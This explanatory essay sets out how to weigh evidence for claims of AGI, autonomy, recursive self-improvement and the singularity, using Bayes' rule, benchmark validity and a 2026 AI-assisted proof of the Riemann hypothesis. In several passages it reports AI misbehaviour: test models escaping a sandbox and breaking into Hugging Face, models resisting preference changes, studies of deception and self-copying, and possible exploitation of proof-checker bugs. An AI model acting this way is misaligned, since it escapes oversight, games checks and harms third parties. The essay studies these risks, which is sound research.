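# Evidence standards for telling narrow AI advances from general intelligence, autonomy and self-improvement

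## The claims and the terms they use

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems to do things people need intelligence to do, such as playing chess or proving a theorem. For most of the field's history, each program did one such thing, but the systems of the 2020s do many. Their arrival has brought a series of milestone claims, which are public statements that a system, or the field as a whole, has crossed a named threshold. The thresholds people name most often are artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine that matches people across a wide range of mental work, and the singularity, a period of runaway technological change. People often mean different things by each term.

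In July 2026 Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, said on a podcast that "we're now, like, in the singularity". ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) defined the singularity as the point at which AI can improve itself. That definition is the reporter's, and the article quotes none from Altman.

Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived" on the social network X on 6 September, three days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a model trained on Nvidia's chips. He had been more guarded with investors eleven days earlier. According to *Jensen Huang Declares “AGI Has Arrived”* (Duprey, 2026), he told them the industry could already say it had AGI "for many tasks", and that such milestones were by now "kind of senseless".

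A run of proofs followed in November. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the largest was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, worked on it with the company's model Claude, and proof-checking software confirmed every step, according to the article. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (Franzen, 2026) says this fell short of a "post-human Singularity", since people still set the agenda, but that the world had clearly crossed a threshold. *We Are Already Entering the Singularity* (Bauschard, 2026) does not include the reservation that people still set the agenda.

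Huang, Altman and Bauschard make different kinds of claims. Huang's post is about what a system can do at one date, so in principle somebody could check it by giving the system enough tasks. Altman's remark, if ABC read it correctly, is about a process that happens over time, so no test of a single model would settle it. Bauschard starts from results in mathematics and science and argues that they lead to the singularity through a loop, in which AI produces new knowledge and some of that knowledge is used to build better AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, took a similar step in a post that Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the proof to work on anything that people can definitely test, including "make AI better at making AI". He meant this as a warning about what may come next. Getting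 from a theorem to a singularity this way takes several separate claims, and a person could accept the early ones and reject the later ones.

### Five kinds of claim

The most modest claims are about capability, meaning how well a system performs a given kind of task under stated conditions. The conditions matter because a time limit or a second attempt can change the result. Chess engines are the standard example. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and today's engines play far better than any human, but a chess engine cannot answer a letter or even play draughts.

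The chess engine lacks generality, which is the range of tasks a system can do or learn, not how well it does any one of them. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, treats level and generality as independent dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general, because people could ask them for almost anything, even though they could barely put a sentence together. A claim of AGI asserts both generality and a level, usually the human one, and much of the disagreement comes from people focusing on different halves of the claim. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser that AGI came when machines began to have language, which is a judgement about generality. He also said that many people now use "AGI" for what he would call superintelligence, a much higher level.

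Autonomy is how much of a task a system completes without a person choosing its goals, steering it, correcting it or checking its work. A thermostat can run a boiler unattended all winter but can do nothing else, so autonomy requires neither generality nor much capability. A very capable system can also lack autonomy. VentureBeat reports that Alpöge and Claude worked on the Riemann proof for roughly six weeks, and the proof's validity doesn't depend on which of them had the ideas. Autonomy also comes in degrees. According to Bauschard, Google says its Cogentic system, a team of AI agents, produced six research papers in the autumn of 2026 with no human involvement after the initial prompt, though a person still wrote that prompt.

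Recursive self-improvement is feedback in which AI systems help build better AI systems. Authors differ on how strong the feedback must be and how far people may take part in it. It does not require generality. Much of the computing time in current AI goes to multiplying matrices (rectangular grids of numbers), so a program that could only find faster ways to multiply them might speed up the training of later systems. Bauschard cites a proof, released by OpenAI in October 2026, that two *n*-by-*n* matrices can be multiplied using a number of arithmetic operations that grows no faster than about *n* to the power 2.25. The previous record was about 2.37. However, this kind of bound describes what happens as the matrices become extremely large, and it may not make any program in use faster. Conversely, a fully general system would contribute little to the next generation of AI if the company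 that owned it used it only for office work.

The singularity is a supposed period in which technological or economic growth accelerates without apparent limit or becomes unpredictable. AI that helps to build better AI would not necessarily cause one. If each generation's gain is half the previous one (10 percent, then 5, then 2.5, and so on), the total improvement never exceeds about 21 percent, even if the process continues forever. A singularity would require gains that stay steady, grow, or arrive at ever shorter intervals. The two parts of the definition can also occur separately, since a war makes the future unpredictable without causing growth.

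### Models, agents and tests

Most of the systems in these arguments are built around a language model, a program that takes a stretch of text and computes which words are likely to come next. Developers train the model by running a huge quantity of text through it and adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, so that its predictions improve. Predicting text well requires grammar and, as Musser explains, considerable knowledge of the world. This is partly why a program trained to predict words can answer questions about law or chemistry. Further rounds of training then reward helpful answers and correct solutions.

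A trained model's weights ordinarily stay fixed while people use it. The model works from those weights and the text it is given, and nothing carries over to the next conversation unless other software saves notes and supplies them again. This matters for claims that a system is "improving itself". A system that does better on its tenth attempt because it kept notes on the first nine has the same weights as before. A model that writes code for training its successor has not changed its own weights either, although it may have contributed to a better model.

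An agent is a model that software runs in a loop. The model proposes an action, such as searching the web or running a program. The software carries out the action and returns the result to the model as text, and the model then proposes another action, until the task is over. An agent can carry out long sequences of actions this way, including some that nobody intended. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped a sealed environment and broken into another AI company, Hugging Face, to look for material that would help them complete the test, as ABC News reported.

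A harness is the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions during a test. The same model can do well in one harness and badly in another, so a score reflects both the model and the harness. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, recommends testing the whole system with its built-in tools, partly because developers often do not disclose how the parts fit together. It concedes that this awkwardly makes a model's apparent intelligence depend on its harness, as though picking up a calculator made a person more intelligent.

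Most tests of AI are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark measures ability only if the system has not already seen the answers, and a model trained on much of the internet may well have seen them. Burnell and colleagues therefore want test questions kept private. They also want people to attempt the same questions under the same conditions, so that "human level" refers to measured human performance.

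Benchmarks can also become saturated, which means that top systems score so high that the benchmark no longer tells them apart. If three models answer 97, 98 and 98 questions out of 100, the test cannot rank them, and a far better fourth model could score at most two points higher than the best of them. GPT-6 Astra came close to a perfect score on several tests at its release while trailing Claude in other areas, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. A near-perfect score shows that a system has mastered the tasks in the test, but not how it would do on harder or different ones.

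### Where the terms came from

The vocabulary comes from a small group of researchers who were unhappy with their field. In the 1990s and early 2000s most AI projects aimed at single tasks, and the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil was already using "narrow AI" as the opposite of "strong AI". Pennachin and Goertzel wrote the opening chapter of the book that spread the term "artificial general intelligence". Their chapter, *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, applies "narrow AI" to programs that show intelligence in one specialised area, such as chess, medical diagnosis, driving or mathematical theorem-proving. Theorem-proving also set off the commentary of November 2026, but Claude, unlike the programs they had in mind, does a great deal besides mathematics.

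"Artificial general intelligence" has two independent origins. Mark Gubrud used the phrase in a 1997 paper on future technology and its risks, for systems that would rival the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and be usable in almost any operation that would otherwise need a human mind. Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin adopted it a few years later as the title of their book. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Goertzel recalls that he thought their working title, "Real AI", was too controversial, and that his former employee Shane Legg suggested "Artificial general intelligence" in "2002 or so". Burnell and colleagues, who include Legg, date the suggestion to 2001. Goertzel had doubts about "general" even as he adopted it, because every real system will be better at some kinds of problem than others.

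The book's early definition, as Burnell and colleagues quote it, already combined capability, generality and autonomy. It covers solving varied problems in varied contexts, self-understanding, "autonomous self-control", and learning to solve problems that the system did not know about when its makers built it. OpenAI's charter gives a different definition: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A system that outperformed people at most paid work but could learn nothing new after its training might meet the charter's definition but not the book's.

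The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell says in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* that common definitions of artificial general intelligence dropped physical tasks once it became clear that robots would keep struggling to handle objects. The definitions then covered only mental work, and later only what a person can do at a computer with an internet connection. Some researchers dislike the term altogether. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI when it caught on, remembers it as a slight on everyone whose project had a narrower aim. The psychologist Alison Gopnik denies that general intelligence exists in people or machines, arguing that different problems need different abilities and that some of those abilities conflict.

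The older term "intelligence explosion" comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good, whose short argument still underlies most talk of a singularity. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good thought an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, as quoted in History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*. His argument starts with a machine that already surpasses people at everything. Bauschard's loop starts with much less, only systems whose discoveries feed into the work of building AI, so Good's conclusion does not automatically apply to it. Whether better machines lead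 to an explosion also depends on how much better each generation is and how quickly it comes, which Good's definition leaves open.

### Why the distinctions matter

Safety rules need a trigger, and each of the five kinds of claim provides a different one. In April 2026 Anthropic decided against releasing its model Mythos because people might use it to get past cybersecurity protections across the internet, ABC News reported. That concern was about capability in one field, so Anthropic could act on it without deciding whether Mythos was AGI. A rule against AI systems doing AI research without supervision would depend on autonomy instead, and a system with no dangerous cybersecurity skill could still break it. Rules that refer only to "AGI" are harder to apply. The computer scientist Pei Wang told Scientific American that a regulation to fit all the definitions is "simply impossible", and Mitchell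 made the related point that changing the definition can change how a policy applies.

The same difficulty arises in contracts, where money is at stake. Suppose a licence lets one company use another's models until AGI arrives. If AGI means what Agüera y Arcas means by it, the licence expired several years ago, and if Huang's post counts, it expired in September 2026. Under the definition in OpenAI's charter, the parties would first have to compare the system with people across most of the paid work in the economy, and they would probably disagree about which people to compare it with.

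A forecast of AGI can be scored only if the forecaster has written down beforehand which tasks count, which people the system has to match, and how well. TechSpot notes that Altman and Masayoshi Son of the investment company SoftBank had predicted AGI by 2030, while Huang and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, think it is already here. Their disagreement could be about the state of the technology or only about what "AGI" means. Forecasts about the Riemann hypothesis were easier to score. By Yudkowsky's account, which Mowshowitz quotes, forecasters still expected a solution around 2035 a week before Alpöge released his. Anyone could see within a day or so that they were about nine years off, because software can check whether a proof is valid.

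## When an observation supports one claim over another

A result favours generality over narrow skill only if a general system would have been more likely to produce it than a narrow one. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis settled whether the hypothesis is true, but people still disagree about what kind of system found it, and the difficulty of the problem does not settle this. If a system that was brilliant at mathematics and poor at everything else would have found the proof about as often as a general one, the proof is only weak evidence of generality.

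Statisticians express this with the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable an observation is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is. Let G be the hypothesis that a system can do a wide range of mental work well, N the rival hypothesis that its skill covers only mathematics and a few fields like it, and E the observation. Bayes' rule, a basic theorem of probability, then gives:

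P(G | E) / P(N | E) = P(G) / P(N) × P(E | G) / P(E | N)

The left-hand side is the odds on G after the observation, and the right-hand side is the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio.

The figures below are illustrative, since nobody has measured these probabilities. Suppose a person initially gives G a probability of 20 percent, or odds of 1 to 4, and then a famous proof appears. They think the proof had a probability of 0.6 under generality and 0.5 under narrow skill. The ratio is 1.2, so the odds become 1.2 to 4 and the probability of G rises to 23 percent. Suppose instead that the system succeeds at an unfamiliar kind of job, such as sorting out the neglected accounts of a small charity, and that this had a probability of 0.5 under generality and 0.05 under narrow skill. The ratio is 10, and the probability of G rises to about 71 percent. The calculation doesn't depend on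 how many people could have done each task, though thousands of bookkeepers could have done the accounts and very few people could have found the proof. If both probabilities for the proof were a hundred times smaller, 0.006 and 0.005, the ratio would still be 1.2.

People can reasonably dispute the inputs. Someone who thinks deep mathematics needs most of the abilities people call intelligence would give the proof a much lower probability if the system had only narrow skill, and so would get a larger ratio.

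The example also assumes that somebody picked the job beforehand and would have reported a failure. Companies mostly choose what to announce. If a company quietly tried 20 such jobs and publicised one success, the evidence is "at least one success in 20 attempts". If the attempts are independent, the probability of this is about 0.64 under narrow skill and close to 1 under generality, so the ratio falls from 10 to about 1.6.

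An observation with a high ratio often has to come from an experiment designed to tell the claims apart. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, Melanie Mitchell's write-up of her 2025 NeurIPS keynote, gives the example of Clever Hans, a German horse who tapped out the answers to sums with his hoof. He could do this with his trainer absent, and an official study in 1904 concluded that his abilities were genuine. The psychologist Oscar Pfungst then found that Hans failed when the questioner did not know the answer or when he could not see their face. Hans was reading people's expressions to learn when to stop tapping. His correct answers before Pfungst's trials had been about as probable for a horse that read faces as for a horse that could add.

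### Ten proofs and one proof

The large number of questions Hans answered did not help distinguish between the hypotheses, and much the same is true of theorems. If ten famous proofs each had a likelihood ratio of 1.2, multiplying the ratios would give about 6.2, enough to move the person in the example from 20 percent to 61 percent. But multiplying them is valid only if, under each hypothesis, one success leaves the probability of the next unchanged. That condition fails here because the first proof shows that the system is very good at mathematics, which is compatible with narrow skill. A further proof is then highly probable under both hypotheses, say 0.9, so its ratio is 1, and the ten proofs together have a ratio of about 1.2.

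Ten successes at ten very different jobs would be closer to separate pieces of evidence, but they could still have a common cause. For example, the developer might have trained the system on all ten.

### The first-step fallacy

Many people skip the counting and treat a single success as a first step towards full AI. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, borrowing a term from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, called this the first-step fallacy. It is the belief that researchers have been "inching along a continuum" with full AI at the far end, so that any improvement in a program, however small, is progress towards it. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to counting a monkey's first climb up a tree as progress towards a moon landing. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Mitchell (2021) found people using "first step", or a similar phrase, about the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's question-answering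 system Watson, and OpenAI's language model GPT-3.

The history of computer chess supports Dreyfus. Deep Blue won by searching enormous numbers of positions and scoring them with rules its makers had tuned for chess, and its stronger successors are still only chess engines. Kasparov's defeat was about as likely whether or not progress in chess was a step toward general intelligence.

Go is a less clear-cut case. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the leading professional Lee Sedol in 2016, could only play Go. DeepMind then built AlphaZero, which used one algorithm to learn Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi, each from scratch. The method therefore worked more widely, but only on other games with fixed rules, a clear winner and unlimited practice. AlphaGo also relied on training by reward, which developers now use as part of training language models. AlphaGo may therefore have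 been a step towards more general AI, though nobody could have known that from the match alone.

Language models are the hard case for Dreyfus. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in the field, describes how next-word prediction on fairly unsorted web text produced models that overtook specialised programs at one language task after another. This evidence differs from a win at chess because it covers many tasks. If next-word prediction were a narrow trick, success at translation would give little reason to expect success at summarising or answering questions, yet the models succeeded at those too. GPT-3 therefore looks like the weakest of Mitchell's three examples. Mitchell also expected the field's cycle of booms and "AI winters" to continue, but there has been no winter in the five years since her paper. Her objection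 to the inference itself still holds, since success across language tasks does not show that the same approach will reach human-level work of every kind.

Epoch AI also describes two possible explanations for the spread, which it calls a "deep" world and a "contingent" one. In the deep world, models' performance on unrelated tasks depends on a single underlying ability, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In the contingent world, the abilities are separate, and models get better at all of them because customers want them all and developers pay to improve each one.

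Benchmark scores are not much use for telling narrow advances from general intelligence. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one statistical factor accounts for 75 percent of the variation in the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports 90 percent for 19 models on five benchmarks, compared with the 40 to 60 percent usual in tests of people. These figures are weak evidence of general intelligence because, as Epoch AI points out, scores would look much the same with or without it. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1.

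Epoch AI also found a faint second pattern, nicknamed "Claudiness". Relative to their overall level, Anthropic's Claude models were better at acting as agents and worse at vision and perhaps mathematics. Epoch AI took this as slight evidence for the contingent world, reasoning that Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents and the skill had not carried over to advanced mathematics. Claude has since helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. That could mean that general ability caught up or that Anthropic started working on mathematics, and the proof alone is not enough to tell which. Epoch AI suggests testing models on something unusual that was not in their training, but outsiders do not know what the training included.

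### Whether a test measures what its name suggests

In her 2021 paper, Mitchell also criticizes the names researchers give to benchmarks. One was called the "RACE Reading Comprehension Dataset", and after models beat people on tests of that kind, CNN ran the headline "Computers are getting better than humans at reading". The models had often learned statistical shortcuts that worked on the test questions but not much beyond them. Psychologists would say that such a test lacks construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the property it is said to measure.

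Correlations between scores can partly show whether a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two classic requirements: tests of the same ability, such as mathematical reasoning, should agree with one another (convergent validity), and they should agree less with tests of other things (discriminant validity). AI benchmarks meet the first requirement well but the second poorly. When Epoch AI compared how benchmarks rank models, the median correlation was 0.79 within a category such as mathematics or coding and 0.68 between categories, where 1 is perfect agreement. Part of the correlation comes from differences in release date, because a 2019 model will trail a 2025 model on almost any test.

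*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), an Oxford-led review, is the broadest check on benchmark design. The review started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, none later than 2024, and a keyword search cut these to 2,189. A language model screened out off-topic papers, leaving 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. For each, a reviewer recorded what the benchmark was supposed to measure, its tasks, its scoring method and what its makers claimed.

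Nearly every paper had at least one weakness. About a fifth never defined the ability they were testing, and 47.8 percent of those that did used a contested definition. Fewer than one benchmark in ten used complete real-world tasks. Only 16 percent of the papers compared results with statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty, so readers of the rest cannot easily tell a real lead from luck. Only 32.4 percent made a comparison with people, and without one a claim of "human level" performance is hard to support. Just over half offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what its makers intended.

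Bean and colleagues illustrate this with GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic word problems. They judge it generally valid as a test of school mathematics. Its makers also presented it as a test of informal reasoning, but that claim needs more support, because a model can fail a problem by misreading it or making an arithmetic mistake. Models also did markedly worse on newly written problems of the same kind, probably because their training data included the originals. A high score is therefore decent evidence that a model can do school mathematics, but weaker evidence of any broader ability.

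The review's percentages are a rough guide to academic practice. Most papers had a single main reviewer, and on the 46 that two people reviewed, agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The sample also excludes benchmarks that companies release without peer review, so the percentages may not apply to the private tests behind the 2026 announcements.

Poor construct validity moves the likelihood ratio towards 1. Suppose a model with real reasoning ability would score highly on a test with probability 0.9, and a model without it would do so with probability 0.8 because it had seen the answers. The ratio is about 1.1. Fresh questions that cut the second probability to 0.2 would raise the ratio to 4.5. *Improving AGI Evaluation* (Hawkins, 2025) proposes a strict version of this, adapted from commercial data science. Developers would train a system only on text from before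 a certain date, then ask it for work that people produced afterwards. Hawkins gives the example of the paper that introduced Bitcoin, which combined existing ideas and needed no experiments. A system that produced something equivalent could not have memorised it. The method is expensive because it requires training a large model from scratch on old text alone.

### Grading what a single study can support

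Experiments that catch a model doing something alarming are a different kind of evidence from benchmark scores. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) developed a way to grade such experiments. They define loss of control as developers no longer being able to reliably predict or steer what a system does. They examined 19 studies relevant to eight properties that might lead to it, including strategic deception, self-preservation and the ability to copy itself to other computers.

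Each pairing of a study with a property was graded separately, because one experiment can be good evidence for one claim and poor evidence for another. Three of the authors independently scored each pairing as "reasonable", "proceed with caution" or "insufficient" on construct validity, content validity (whether the experiment covers the whole property or only part of it) and external validity (whether the result would hold outside the laboratory). They settled differences by majority vote. A single "insufficient" made the evidence "speculative". Otherwise, a majority of "proceed with caution" scores made the claim "weakly plausible" or "weakly implausible", depending on whether the result supported or contradicted it, and a majority of "reasonable" scores made it "highly plausible" or "highly implausible".

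Six of the eight properties were rated weakly plausible. Self-copying was rated speculative because the two studies of it conflicted, and situational awareness (a model's knowledge of what it is and the situation it is in) was rated weakly implausible. No study was rated "reasonable" for external validity. In a 2024 experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues, for example, a model appeared to resist having its preferences changed, but it did so much less once the experimenters stopped telling it explicitly that a change was coming. The evaluation group METR's work on time horizons, which measures how long a task agents can complete, was rated "caution" on all three questions as evidence of agency. Completing long programming tasks without help does not show that a system could do the same in an unrelated field.

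The grades describe the quality of the evidence, and Uuk and colleagues note that "weakly plausible" does not mean "unlikely". The grades also depend heavily on how strict the rater is. When the researchers imagined a stricter rater, most of the properties dropped to speculative, and situational awareness ranged from highly implausible with a strict rater to weakly plausible with a generous one. Their rules also give little extra credit for multiple assessments of the same property, so strategic deception, with seven, has the same grade as a property with one. If the seven were independent, they would be much stronger evidence under Bayes' rule, but most relied on heavily guided scenarios and may share a flaw. The assessments cover models up to mid-2025, before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. That incident reached a real company's computers, so it adds evidence where the graded studies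 were weakest.

### When a failed test counts

Failures, which sceptics rely on as heavily as enthusiasts do on successes, should be weighed the same way. Their weight depends on how likely a capable system was to fail. With clumsy instructions and no tools, a capable system might fail with probability 0.6 and an incapable one with probability 0.95, so a failure favours incapacity by a ratio of only about 1.6. If the testers had done their best to help, and a capable system would have failed with probability only 0.1, the same failure would favour incapacity by a ratio of 9.5.

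Psychologists distinguish competence, what someone is able to do, from performance, what they do on a given test. Because babies under about nine months did not search for hidden objects, Jean Piaget thought they did not know the objects still existed. Many later researchers think the babies know but forget, or cannot coordinate the search. Mitchell's lecture describes a parallel in her group's work with grid puzzles. Given the puzzles as images, models sometimes stated the right rule but produced a wrong grid because they had misjudged its dimensions. Given the puzzles as text, about 30 percent of the models' correct grids came with a rule that was wrong or not the intended one, compared with roughly 10 percent for people. Counting only correct grids therefore understated the models' grasp of the rules when the puzzles were images and overstated it when they were text.

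Some failures are hard to attribute to the test conditions. *Jagged Intelligence*, a later essay by Mitchell in The Yale Review, describes how Apple researchers added an irrelevant detail to simple word problems, such as five of the kiwis in a basket being smaller than average. All the models they tested in 2025 did substantially worse than on the original versions. Lack of tools can't explain the drop, since the same models had managed the original problems under the same conditions. A failure is evidence about a particular system at a particular date, so models of late 2026 would not necessarily fail on the same problems.

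If success at a test would raise the probability of a hypothesis, failure must lower it. In the bookkeeping example, success raises the probability of generality from 20 percent to 71 percent, and failure lowers it to about 12 percent. An enthusiast who would count success as evidence but blame failure on bad prompting is not testing the hypothesis, and neither is a sceptic who would count failure but dismiss success as pattern-matching. Someone who can name no result that would change their mind has, in effect, set every likelihood ratio to 1, so the failures they collect can't support their view either.

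Dreyfus sometimes made claims that could be proved wrong. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, singled out Dreyfus's argument that a computer-controlled arm could not be expected to move fast enough for ping-pong. Papert was a hostile critic, but engineers could test this claim, and robots have since played table tennis against people. A 2022 claim by the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning, which Mitchell quotes in her essay, is harder to evaluate. It holds that a system trained on language alone "will never approximate human intelligence". The quoted sentence doesn't specify what would count as approximating human intelligence, and developers now train many leading models on images as well as text.

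Hawkins notes a common complaint that people keep changing their minds about which tasks need intelligence. Sometimes they are right to do so. The way machines won at chess, for example, showed that the game needed less intelligence than people had supposed. The change is more suspect when people make it only after a machine has succeeded and won't say, before the next attempt, which result would count as evidence of intelligence.

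## Capability: what success in one field shows

The claim "Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis", even if true, wouldn't help anyone predict how Claude will do on the next problem. A complete capability claim includes the system, the tasks, the tools and budget, the number of attempts, the success rate and who checked the results. Headlines tend to give only the system and the task.

### The parts of a capability claim

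A claim about capability can be unclear about which system it means, because a name like Claude or GPT covers many models. The harness also affects results. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 in the standard harness and 100 percent in one adapted for OpenAI's models. The task can be unclear too. "Good at mathematics" could mean proving someone else's statement, finding a counterexample, or deciding which questions are worth asking. A system might be excellent at proofs but unable to choose good questions.

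Leaving out the number of attempts can make a weak result sound strong. A model that solves a problem on one try in five has about an 89 percent chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of solving it at least once in ten tries. Someone could then truthfully say that the model solved the problem, even though it usually fails. The budget matters for the same reason, since more money buys more and longer attempts.

OpenAI's release of several hundred mathematical results in October 2026 shows how hard it can be to establish a success rate. Williams puts the number at 706. Leo Torres (2026) cites a count of 377, most of them from a single prompt, in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, a digest of reports on AI in science. Sophie Huiberts (2026) counts 372 results spread over 719 documents in *This is normal bad work* and accuses OpenAI of slicing its work thinly, which may explain why the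 counts differ. None of these figures is a success rate, which also depends on how many problems the model tried. Solving 372 problems would be a success rate of about 37% if the model tried 1,000, but less than 0.4% if it tried 100,000.

The October results also show why it matters who checked them. Huiberts alleges that the papers contain errors serious enough to justify retraction. According to Torres, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London noted in mid-November that nobody had yet run the standard computer tests on many of them.

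### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann zeta function maps complex numbers to complex numbers, and its zeros, the inputs where it equals zero, govern how the prime numbers are distributed. Some zeros are easy to find, at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The Riemann hypothesis is that all the remaining zeros have real part 1/2. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge released a proof of this and of the same statement for a related family, the Dirichlet *L*-functions. He published it only in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. It has 175,187 files and about 17 million lines.

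Alpöge credits the machine's share of the work to "Claude" without further detail. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) describes the system as "an internal AI model", meaning one that Anthropic had for its own use. A customer using a public version of Claude that week could not assume it had the same ability.

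Alpöge chose the problem himself and had planned to work on it since he was a student. According to *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly column on mathematics and AI, the result seems to have needed his expertise, unlike other recent AI proofs. He had worked with Claude on various problems for months, and his timeline for this argument starts on 6 October and ends with a finished proof in mid-November. This could explain why an earlier instalment of the column, which Torres summarises, describes months of repeated, expert-guided work, while VentureBeat reported six weeks.

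Alpöge says that he supplied the opening strategy and Claude supplied much of what followed. The work started from a method that the mathematician Sergei Stepanov used to prove a counterpart of the hypothesis, with polynomials in place of whole numbers. Stepanov's method depends on building a function that vanishes many times over at the same points, and whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of this repeated vanishing. Alpöge had found two ideas that worked together in a simplified version of the problem, and he steered the work towards a full-scale setting that resembled it. Claude then proposed linking a long chain of "theta lifts", a construction from an advanced part of number theory, so that each link served as one extra repetition. For a sum over the whole numbers up to *X*, the chain would have about √*X* links. Alpöge says that this part of the subject is outside his expertise,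 and that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

This is the best evidence available, but it isn't very strong. It is one participant's recollection, written within days, and Claude compiled the timeline. Alpöge works for the company that sells Claude, which might incline him to praise it, but he had also just solved the most important problem of his life, which gives him a reason to remember his own part as larger than it was. Quanta reports that his sketch of the argument makes no sense to other specialists, so they can't yet use it to settle the matter.

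The number of runs is also unclear, because Alpöge describes a continuous back-and-forth rather than separate attempts that could be counted. At least one earlier effort failed. Anthropic reports that when Claude was asked to attempt the hypothesis in the summer of 2026, it did not find a proof but accidentally arrived at a different result about the zeta function.

The checking, by contrast, is well documented. Eight days before the release, Buzzard had posted four questions to ask of any AI-written Lean proof: whether the formal statement means what mathematicians mean by it, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that exact statement, and whether it exploits a bug in Lean's kernel, the small program that accepts or rejects each step. Volunteers answered all four within about a day, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).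 Experts had already vetted the formal statement, which came from Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Dozens of people compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that the final theorem was Mathlib's statement, and several separately written checkers accepted the proof.

It was reasonable to worry about a bug in the Lean kernel. Joachim Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche* that AI models had become very good at finding such bugs, and that some people wondered whether an agent might exploit one instead of doing the mathematics. He has not seen an agent try this unless somebody asked it to. Breitner had just written a checker, con-leche, which comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof. Andrew Sutherland (2026), a mathematician at MIT, recorded in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that con-leche took three and a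 quarter minutes to check the Riemann proof. He ran his checks with the help of Claude Code, an Anthropic product. That would be a problem if his were the only checks, but the checkers are fixed programs and many other people got the same verdict.

Understanding the proof has taken longer. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length. Michael Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that it also passed every check. Rubinstein has also written a 265-page guide to the argument, with help from Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini, but the guide uses thirteen statements without proving them.

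### What the proof establishes

The claim is that an unreleased Claude model proved the Riemann hypothesis in about six weeks, with Lean checking the work and an expert choosing the problem and setting the direction. The cost and the number of false starts are unknown. One success is enough to show that the model, Lean and an expert together can do mathematics at the highest level, since nobody writes a long valid proof by luck. But it doesn't establish a success rate, so a mathematician who tried another famous problem with the same model would have little idea what to expect.

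In the post that Mowshowitz reproduces, Yudkowsky rightly points out that sceptics can't easily dismiss the Riemann hypothesis as a famous problem that happened to be easy for AI, as they could with earlier results, because people had been naming it for decades as the problem to watch. This removes the suspicion that somebody chose the problem after the fact, but an outsider still can't tell which other great problems the model tried and failed to solve.

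The proof doesn't show whether the model can work autonomously, because Alpöge was involved throughout. A fair test would give the same model the problem statement twice, first alone and then working with a specialist from another field. The failed attempt in the summer is closest to the first condition, but it may have used a weaker model. OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt, are better evidence of autonomy even though the problems were less famous.

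The proof shows impressive breadth within mathematics. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio, whom Torres cites, said that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. The proof is much weaker evidence of ability in other fields. Williams suggests that AI models might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding or produce a podcast.

### Why fields with cheap checking advance first

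AI has advanced fastest in games, programming and mathematics, where a computer can quickly check whether an attempt succeeded. Automatic checking lets developers train a model on millions of problems and reward the right answers without paying anyone to mark them. After training, the model can make many attempts at a problem and keep one that passes the check.

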